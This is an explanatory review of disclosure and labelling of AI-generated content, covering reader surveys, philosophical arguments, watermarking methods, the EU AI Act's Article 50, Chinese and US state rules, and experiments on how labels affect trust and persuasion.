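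Writers are poor judges of how much readers want to know about AI use. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people imaginary reading and writing situations. People in the reader's role considered disclosure necessary more often than people in the writer's role. When the AI took the lead in the writing, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. The writer's effort had no significant effect, which fits the argument above that effort matters only to some audiences.

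### Fisher's case for labelling

Fisher argues that social media platforms should make users label synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio or text produced by generative AI. The argument rests on several reasons that add up, so it can still hold if some of them fail.

Three of the arguments concern truth. Synthetic images and recordings are often inaccurate, because people mostly use the tools to show things that never happened. They are also unusually convincing. Viewers trust photographs because a camera responds mechanically to light. They are wary of drawings, which can show anything, but a synthetic image can show anything and still look like a photograph. For text, which has no equivalent of the camera, Fisher relies on the argument that language models make different mistakes from people. A reader can often spot a human bluffer by asking what he hopes to gain, but that won't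 expose a citation that a model has made up.

Other arguments concern expression. If Jane Austen's *Emma* turned out to be AI-generated, readers could no longer credit a person with its wit. If bots wrote a wave of posts calling for a new British voting system, people could reasonably discount the posts, since bots can't vote. Fisher also worries that if nobody can tell sincere speakers from machines, people will stop expecting sincerity from anyone, but admits this is speculative.

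The argument about photographs is the most durable because it depends on what viewers take an image to be, not on how often AI systems make mistakes. The argument about text depends on the models of 2024, and Fisher accepts that it needs regular review as the technology improves. Fisher also hopes that labels will put readers on their guard against persuasive text, but labels barely changed how persuasive policy messages were in the experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025).

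Fisher sees no argument for labelling text that users paste from ChatGPT into a post as their own, because by adopting it they make it part of their own expression. This is right about free speech and accountability. But the walking club also adopted its description by publishing it, and readers still needed to know that nobody had seen the stream.

Fisher acknowledges several obstacles to labelling. Some users will not label their posts, and some AI tools leave no trace that a platform could detect. People may then trust unlabelled posts too much, or companies may give up on labelling. Labels also cost money that smaller platforms might spend better elsewhere, and they can spoil a joke. In principle only plausible content needs a label, but Fisher suspects that platforms could not reliably make that distinction and thinks labelling everything would be better than labelling nothing. For the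 other obstacles, Fisher mostly calls for perseverance and research on how users respond. As Fisher says, the article establishes a good reason to label but does not compare labelling with other uses of the same money.

In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, a second article from 2024, Fisher, Howard and Kira treat labelling as one case of a general interest in sources. Someone reading an essay that disputes climate change wants to know whether an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a chatbot wrote it. They call labelling commendable but highly limited, because the users who most need to label their posts will refuse to do so. They therefore want platforms to remove harmful posts under the same rules whether a person or a machine produced them.

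### Penalties for honesty

Disclosing AI use often has downsides for the people who do it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. According to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), authors who honestly disclose AI use report shame or unease.

When readers can't check a work, it can be reasonable for them to trust it less because AI produced it, but they can easily lower their trust too far. Suppose that, after the same check, 2% of a hospital's leaflets drafted by people contain a mistake and 3% of those drafted by an AI system do. A patient who throws a leaflet away on reading "made with AI" is treating it as worthless over a difference of one percentage point.

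This objection is a good reason to choose the wording carefully, but it does not justify silence. Keeping the fact from patients because some will overreact also keeps it from those who would weigh it sensibly, and patients who find out later may trust the hospital less. The hospital can instead disclose it and say who checked the leaflet, which helps patients keep it in proportion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which distrust of AI-written text arose when people believed that only some of the texts in front of them were AI-generated. If uncertainty adds to this distrust, vague labels will probably make it worse.

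### Second-language and disabled writers

The penalty falls unevenly. AI-assisted writing is growing fastest among less established scientists in non-English-speaking countries (2025). If a Brazilian biologist has an AI system correct her English while a wealthier colleague pays an editor, and only AI help needs a label, only the biologist is penalized. *A seldom-mentioned question*, a post on a Springer Nature forum, calls mandatory disclosure "a covert mechanism of scrutiny and punishment" for disadvantaged authors. The writer Winters, in *All Art Is Human Art, Part 3*, objects that labels imposed on authors also hurt people who need AI as assistive technology.

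The objection succeeds against rules that require a label for every use of AI, but the argument for disclosure doesn't support those rules. Correcting the biologist's grammar doesn't change what readers should think of her data. A journal can state openly that language help is exempt, so she isn't hiding anything by leaving it out.

Staying silent about AI use does not protect such writers either, because readers guess. Participants in the study *LLM or Human?* (2026) sometimes inferred AI use from fluency and word choice, which can also reflect a writer's language background. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions anecdotal evidence that both readers and detection software mistake autistic people's writing for AI output. If it were customary to say briefly what AI did and did not do, these writers could answer the suspicion. But this would help only if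 readers believed them, and the philosopher Nicolas Delon fears they won't. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026), he agreed with a speculation that people who distrust AI will give well-known scholars the benefit of the doubt but not unknown ones.

### When most writing involves AI

More than half of recent astronomy papers have had help from a language model, according to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026). Labeling all of them "made with AI" would not distinguish an author who used a model to fix commas from one who let it interpret the data. Image labels have had the same problem. Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues (2025) note in *Content Authenticities* that LinkedIn and Meta at first marked whole images as AI-generated even if someone had used AI to edit only a small part.

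Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, recommend more specific statements that tell people what AI generated, how it was verified, and who verified it. They concede that nobody could write such statements for billions of posts. Their proposal therefore suits journals, hospitals and newsrooms. A crude label may still be the best option for a realistic video of an event that never happened.

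### When liars gain

If 60 of 100 authors use AI in ways readers would want to know about, and only 20 of them say so, the unlabelled texts come from 40 authors who used AI that way and 40 who did not. Readers who take a missing label as a sign of human work are then wrong half the time, and only the 20 authors who disclosed are penalised. The astronomy study found that the telltale vocabulary it measured fell by more than half within three years while AI use rose, so editors who look for it will catch fewer and fewer people. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) likewise predicts that writers will not disclose AI use when they think nobody will notice.

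In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model a platform whose viewers value content less when it is labelled as AI-generated. The platform detects hidden AI use only some of the time, and viewers distrust creators who are caught. Requiring disclosure benefits the platform only if AI content is moderately valuable and saves creators a moderate amount of money. As AI improves, the platform's best policy shifts from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to no disclosure rule. Creators as a group lose from mandatory disclosure even when the platform gains. The model supports scepticism about blanket rules on platforms. It is less informative about hospitals or journals, because it assumes a single yes-or-no label and judges the rule mainly by its effects on profit and content quality, leaving out what readers need to act safely.

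Honest authors still have their duty when other people lie, but a rule that leaves them worse off than liars is unfair and will not last. The astronomy study proposes removing the stigma, which would reduce the reward for hiding. Institutions can also ask for statements that somebody can test, such as "Dr Amin checked the doses on 3 March". Dr Amin could deny this if it were false, and an author who made it up couldn't claim that the rules were unclear.

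In a note, Fisher mentions labeling human content instead. People would then have a reason to prove that they made the work, since the label would benefit them. This could work for photographs, because some cameras attach a cryptographically signed record to each picture. An essay has no such record, and anyone can type "written by a human".

### Matching the disclosure to the reason

A useful disclosure answers the question that gives the audience a reason to care:

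- If the reason is evidential, people need to know how the output came about and what checks it has passed.
- If it concerns accountability, they need the name of a person or organisation that has agreed to answer for the output, and a way to reach them.
- If it concerns authority, they need to know whether the entitled person made the decision or authorised someone or something else to make it.
- If it is expressive, they need to know whose words and thoughts they are hearing.

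Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to summarise the council's 300-page budget. Readers want to rely on the figures, so the newspaper should link to the budget and name the reporter who checked the figures against it, or say that nobody did. It should also tell readers where to send corrections. Listing every tool would not help them. Germani and Spitale describe a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, and ask which of these layers a label would refer to. If a reporter has checked the quotations against the recording, readers don't need to know that AI made the transcript. Under the EU's code of practice, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media organisations may skip the label if they review the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility.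 That gives readers someone to complain to, but a quick skim could pass for a review, so the note about the figures is still worth printing.

A hospital gives people with diabetes an AI-drafted leaflet on what to do with their insulin when they are ill. The most useful thing to tell them about its source is which clinician checked it, which guideline she used and when. The hospital can mention the AI in the small print, because after a thorough check the AI's involvement is little evidence of whether the leaflet is accurate, and a prominent warning might lead someone to ignore sound instructions. If an AI system then translates the leaflet into Polish, the clinician's check doesn't cover the translation, which should carry a prominent warning until someone who knows both Polish and diabetes care has read it. Authority also matters if the hospital sends out personalised leaflets. A patient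 who reads "take four extra units" needs to know whether her own doctor prescribed that or a system calculated it without anyone's approval.

An economist writing a journal article uses AI to correct her English, write her statistical code and suggest the central argument. She need not mention the corrections. She should make the code available and say how she tested it. She should also say that the argument came from a model, because colleagues will otherwise credit her with it. The philosophy journal *Ethics* has the usual rule that human authors take full responsibility, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. Delon worries that disclosing AI use during peer review will prejudice referees and so encourage authors to hide it. Editors could partly solve this by delaying some of the disclosure. Referees need to know about the code because they may not be able to check it in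 full. They can judge the argument by reading it, so the editor could withhold its origin until they have given a verdict, then disclose it to readers in the published article.

**A wedding speech.** Owen, the best man, has a chatbot write his speech about the groom. Nobody will act on the speech or needs someone to vouch for it, but the guests assume the affection in it is Owen's. If he supplied the stories and the chatbot put them in order, the speech is his and he doesn't need to say anything. If he typed in the couple's names and read out the result, the guests are admiring thoughts he never had. Telling them "I had some help with this" would be enough for most of them, though he may owe his friend a fuller account in private. He should cut any touching story the chatbot made up, because admitting he had help wouldn't make it acceptable.

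### Why a watermark does not identify the author

Watermarks don't make statements like these unnecessary, though people sometimes expect them to. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to choose the next one. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can test for. Because the pattern is in the choice of words, it is evidence about only one part of a text's provenance, whether the model processed the wording.

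Authorship is separate from who chose the words. It concerns who had the ideas, who decided what to keep, and who stands behind the result. Suppose a nurse writes a leaflet in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark, although the nurse decided everything the leaflet tells patients. Suppose instead that a student asks Claude for an original argument and writes it up in his own words. The essay carries no watermark, although the argument isn't his. Better detection would not change either result, because the detector is already right about the wording.

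Anthropic accepts that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and that it has no bearing on ownership or authorship. In its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic adds that a missing mark doesn't show that a text is free of AI. The same problem arises in art. Germani and Spitale imagine an artist who prints an AI-generated sketch, paints over it and adds other elements by hand. If the watermark survives, a label based on it hides her work. If it doesn't, viewers can't tell that AI contributed.

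Sometimes even the author can't separate their own contributions from an AI's. The Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published *Hypnocracy* under the invented name Jianwei Xun and later revealed that he had interwoven his own writing with passages from ChatGPT and Claude. He says it is impossible to tell who wrote what. He can still describe how he worked, as Cable does in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, an article on a University of Kent blog. Cable, who is not a native English speaker, lists ten steps, starting with a handwritten draft and ending with a reading by a human colleague. In between, AI transcribed the draft and suggested edits, each of which she approved or rejected. Readers can judge from the list how far the article is hers, but they have to take her word for most of it, since only she knows which ideas she had written down before she opened ChatGPT.

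## Disclosure laws and the effects of AI labels

Few authors describe their use of AI in ten steps, as Cable did. Since August 2026 the European Union has required a much shorter disclosure in certain situations, and China and some American states have their own rules. Each of these laws addresses some of the reasons people care where an output came from, but not others.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use one in their work. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, they have the following duties:

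- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or to categorise them by biometric features.
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must do the same for AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

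The duty about emotion recognition protects people's privacy and has little to do with the provenance of an output. The others all do.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that telling people they are talking to a chatbot lets them make informed decisions and adjust how far they trust it. The notice helps only a little with the evidential question of whether to trust the answers, because it leaves out how often the system is wrong. It helps more with the other reasons for caring who produced a statement. A customer who knows that no employee is typing has grounds to doubt an offer of compensation, and someone on a dating site can decide whether to send intimate photographs to a company's software.

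The deepfake rule serves an evidential reason, since viewers tend to believe what looks like a recording. Under the Act, a deepfake closely resembles a person, place or event that exists or could plausibly exist, and falsely appears authentic. Computer-generated scenery in a feature film usually isn't a deepfake in this sense, because the audience doesn't expect it to be real. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough. In satire and fiction, however, the deployer may disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

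The rule has a large gap because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. An advertising agency that fakes a video of a head teacher has to label it, but a pupil who fakes one to amuse his friends does not, although he may still be punished under other laws. The provider of the pupil's video tool should have marked the file, but his friends won't see that mark.

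### When an editor's review replaces the label

Article 50 does not require a label on public-interest text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

If a regional newspaper has an AI system draft an article about lead in the drinking water, it can leave out the label if a journalist who knows the subject reviews the article's claims and the newspaper accepts legal responsibility for it. According to the Commission's explanation, spell-checking and other superficial checks do not count. The exception may no longer apply if the AI rewrites the article after the journalist has approved it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the Commission's guidelines as saying that any material AI intervention after sign-off undoes the exception.

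Under Article 50, a publisher can leave AI-generated text on matters of public interest unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review addresses the evidential reason for caring who produced the text, and editorial responsibility addresses the accountability reason. Because both are required, a company that accepts responsibility for articles nobody has read must still label them.

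But the exception depends on a review that readers can't see. Each publisher initially decides whether its own check was thorough enough, and Article 50 does not require it to name the reviewer. The law sets no standard for how many mistakes a review should catch. A reader of the unlabelled article on lead therefore doesn't learn that an AI drafted it or that anyone checked it.

### Dates, fines and the code of practice

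Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the act in July, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2 to start marking outputs. It did not delay Article 50's other duties. Nobody has to label content from before August 2, though the Commission encourages it. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

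A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes it as practical steps for providers and deployers. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), providers add several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers label deepfakes and certain texts. Companies that don't sign must prove their compliance in another way, and may receive more requests for information. According to Anthropic, the code had around 190 signatories in July.

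The EU does not accept a label as a remedy for realistic AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. The July amendment also bans using AI to create such images and bans companies from marketing systems intended for that purpose. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the ban took effect on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban serves an authority reason, since only the person in the picture can give permission.

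### China and two American states

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. They require AI services to add an explicit label, which users can see or hear, to content that might mislead the public. Services must also add an implicit label to the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

Platforms also have to look for labels. When a platform finds an implicit label, it must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the user who posted the content says AI was involved, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and the Measures forbid maliciously removing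 or forging labels.

The Chinese rules therefore cover the pupil with the fake video, whom the EU's visible-label duty leaves out. They also go further on accountability. A user may ask a service for content without an explicit label, but the service must then explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a log for at least six months. The log and the reference number can help the authorities trace who made something. This is useful against fraud but dangerous for people who post political satire. Tracing helps ordinary viewers much less, since they see only that AI was involved.

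American states have concentrated on chatbots. A 2025 Maine law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it is not. Customers have both an authority reason and an accountability reason to know whether they are dealing with a member of staff.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires a clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Repeating the reminder gives the user no new evidence, but it makes sense for an expressive reason, because a teenager can know that a companion is software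 and still, after an evening of affectionate messages, respond as if somebody cared. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

### How companies mark their models' output

AI companies expanded their marking of AI outputs during 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's use of Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, and SynthID, a watermark in the content itself. OpenAI extended this marking from images to audio in July, and to text in the EU in October. It also offers a public tool for checking images and audio. Anthropic marks text from its newer models and now from many older ones. It does so worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the marking to one region.

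Anthropic's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. This family of methods dates back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson. In a simplified version, suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to be a model's next word. The system uses a secret key and the preceding words to compute a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the candidate with the higher number. Over many sentences, it still picks each word about half the time, so readers don't notice the watermark.

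Someone with the key can later recompute the numbers for the words in a finished text. The numbers will average about 0.5 in a text without a watermark, because the writer chose words without regard to them, and about 0.67 in a watermarked text, because each is the higher of two random numbers. With only 10 such choices, a text without a watermark would average 0.67 or more by luck about 3% of the time. With 100 choices, the chance is below one in a hundred million.

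*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), from Uuk's newsletter on the AI Act, quotes critics who say that watermarking must make a model's writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, those under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Google DeepMind also compared users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers from its Gemini model and found no significant difference. The effect on quality therefore seems small for ordinary prose. Short texts are a bigger problem for detection, since a fake health warning or a fraudulent text message can easily be under 150 words.

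The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of words. Only one word correctly completes the title of Newton's *Principia*, and much computer code has to be exact. For the same reason, a person who asks Claude only to correct grammar may get back a text with too few of Claude's words for a test to work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI. This is a realistic concern for translation but less so for light proofreading. Article 50 exempts systems from marking to the extent that they only help with standard editing.

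The marking duty serves an evidential reason, though within limits. Each company's key detects only its own marks, so Anthropic can't detect text from a competitor's model. The watermark also contains no information about the user, which protects privacy but means a mark can't identify anyone to hold accountable for the text.

Most readers can't check a text for the watermark, because Anthropic currently gives its text detector only to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations. Anyone can check a file for its Content Credentials. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, quoted in Uuk's newsletter, says that providers will have to work with platforms to make such marks visible. Until that happens, the marks will mainly help investigators.

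### Disclosure and trust in the person

The clearest effect of AI labels is on trust in the person or organisation that discloses. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In each, some participants learned that a person or organisation had used AI for a task, such as grading, data analysis or design, and others did not. Students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Investors trusted a company 18% less if it disclosed using AI in its advertising, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less if the designer disclosed using AI.

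Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, which summarises the experiments, the drop did not depend on whether participants already suspected AI use or whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A law that makes everyone disclose therefore won't necessarily prevent the loss of trust. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

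The penalty was larger still when somebody else exposed the AI use. Disclosing AI use therefore brings a smaller penalty than being caught, but a larger one than successfully hiding it. This helps explain why He and Bu found so few disclosures in scientific papers.

Part of the penalty is reasonable. Students may have assumed that the professor read their essays, and learning otherwise is some evidence of how seriously she takes the job. But the experiments don't show how much trust is warranted. Participants mostly judged people they had only read about and whose past work they hadn't seen, whereas a student who has had a year of careful comments from a professor has other evidence.

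### Labels and the message itself

In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), Irene Rae measured opinions of the creator and of the content separately. She told participants that a text came from a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI, although people had written all the texts, which covered news, travel, health and jokes. When participants thought AI was involved, they felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but their judgements of the content did not change.

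In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. The messages moved participants' support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

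A non-significant result doesn't prove that labels have no effect, and with roughly 500 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small one. It would probably have detected a label that removed at least half of the persuasive effect. The label "expert AI model" also sounds more authoritative than "AI-generated".

The results of these experiments are consistent with each other if a label mainly changes what people think of the source. Learning that a designer used AI tells people something about the designer. A message about student athletes gives reasons, which participants could weigh without caring who wrote them. Doing so follows the advice in logic textbooks, provided the message relies on reasoning and not on facts the reader can't check.

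Source and message are harder to separate in art and sympathy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment in which 565 participants rated identical paintings. Those who thought AI had made them liked them less and found them less beautiful, novel and meaningful. Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect for sympathetic replies. Both results make sense if people value such works partly as somebody's expression, because changing their view of the maker then changes their view of the work itself. This explanation doesn't account for every result. In an older study, readers also preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written, whereas Rae found no such effect on judgements of the content. A label could reasonably matter to news readers, who have to take many facts on trust, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

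Article 50's label on public-interest text can inform readers about who produced it and may harm the publisher's reputation. The label probably won't make readers much harder to persuade, so it is a poor defence against misleading arguments. Rules against false claims, or a correction next to the claim, address that problem more directly.

### Where readers and writers disagree

Many disclosure rules leave writers to decide when their use of AI is worth mentioning. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, readers saw more need for disclosure than writers did, which suggests that writers will often fail to disclose AI use that readers would want to know about. The experiment varied how the writer had used AI and whether the text's purpose was to evaluate the writer (as with a cover letter), to teach or to entertain.

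The purpose made no overall difference. Participants cared more about the process, and considered disclosure more necessary if the writer couldn't have produced the AI's contribution alone or had put a lot of the AI's text straight into the final version. Article 50's rule for text instead depends on the subject, the purpose of publication and whether an editor takes responsibility. An unreviewed AI-written article on a new tax therefore needs a label. An AI-written short story doesn't, however little its author contributed.

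Readers also want more disclosure than the law requires under the editorial exception. Fang and colleagues cite a survey by Trusting News, an organisation that works with journalists, in which 93.8% of more than 6,000 news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. It is easy to say yes to a survey question, and readers might not want a note about every transcribed interview. But a newspaper that relies on the exception shouldn't assume that its readers would find a label unnecessary.

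Self-declaration is least dependable when the AI has taken the lead, which is also the case where readers' and writers' responses moved in opposite directions. Fang and colleagues also cite research on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people were less likely to acknowledge help from an AI than similar help from a person. A rule to "disclose significant AI use" therefore relies on the judgement of people who are inclined to underrate the AI's contribution. A rule that lists specific cases, such as "say so if the AI proposed the argument", would leave less to their judgement.

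### Suspicion without labels

When books carry no labels, some readers look for signs of AI on their own. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* studied reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories, collected in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each of 863 one- to three-star reviews alleged that AI had written the book. A second model scored a sample of the reviews and agreed almost perfectly with the first.

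Only 4.4% of the critical reviews alleged AI use. The allegation was much more common for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews), but it appeared in every category, including gardening (5.7%). Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more than other critics about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78).

"AI-generated" sometimes seems to have been little more than an insult for formulaic writing. The claim deserves far more weight when several reviewers of the same book independently gave specific evidence, such as passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT answers or an author who did not seem to exist. In experiments that asked people to identify AI-written self-descriptions, participants were right only 50–52% of the time, about the same as guessing. People who use language models daily for writing do much better, and they may be overrepresented among buyers of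 books about AI.

The study measured what reviewers alleged, so it can't establish how many of the suspicions were correct. Its percentages don't describe all readers because it deliberately looked at critical reviews. Still, buyers who rely on star ratings could miss such allegations. The book that drew the most suspicion had an average of 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews alleged AI authorship.

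Voluntary disclosure has not reliably told readers whether a book contains AI text. The study cites an analysis of 14,419 self-published novels matched to Amazon sales records. Books with a substantial amount of detected AI text reached high sales ranks, and none of them disclosed the use of AI. If the detection was accurate, most of their readers probably did not suspect that they were reading AI text.

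### What people infer from a missing label

Labels on some content can make people trust unlabeled content too much. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found this with fact-checking warnings and called it the implied truth effect. In an experiment with 5,271 participants, one group saw warnings on some false headlines and another group saw no warnings. The first group rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than the second group did, apparently because some participants took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

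AI labels could have the same effect. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 realistic videos on a platform are synthetic. If the platform labels 150 of them, 50 of the remaining 850 are synthetic, or about 6%, and viewers are right to trust unlabelled videos more than before. If it labels only 40, 160 of the remaining 960 are synthetic, or about 17%, which is hardly better than the original 20%. But viewers who believe that the law now requires labels may assume that almost none of the unlabelled videos are synthetic.

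A fraudster who uses AI to imitate a bank manager on video will remove the AI labels, and the video will seem more authentic because honest companies label theirs.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues added a "true" label to some accurate headlines, and the implied truth effect disappeared, because participants no longer mistook unchecked headlines for verified ones. A platform could similarly distinguish videos with a verified camera record from videos it knows nothing about. China's label for suspected AI content also shrinks the unlabelled group, but it may wrongly mark human work. A verified camera record shows only how a video was recorded, so a genuine video of a flood can still be posted with a false date and place.

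A missing label means even less on text. In the EU, an unlabeled article about lead in the water may be a journalist's own work, an AI draft that an expert checked, a private person's post that no rule covers, or AI text that a publisher illegally left unlabeled. A reader will learn more by finding out who published the article and whether the water company's test results support it.
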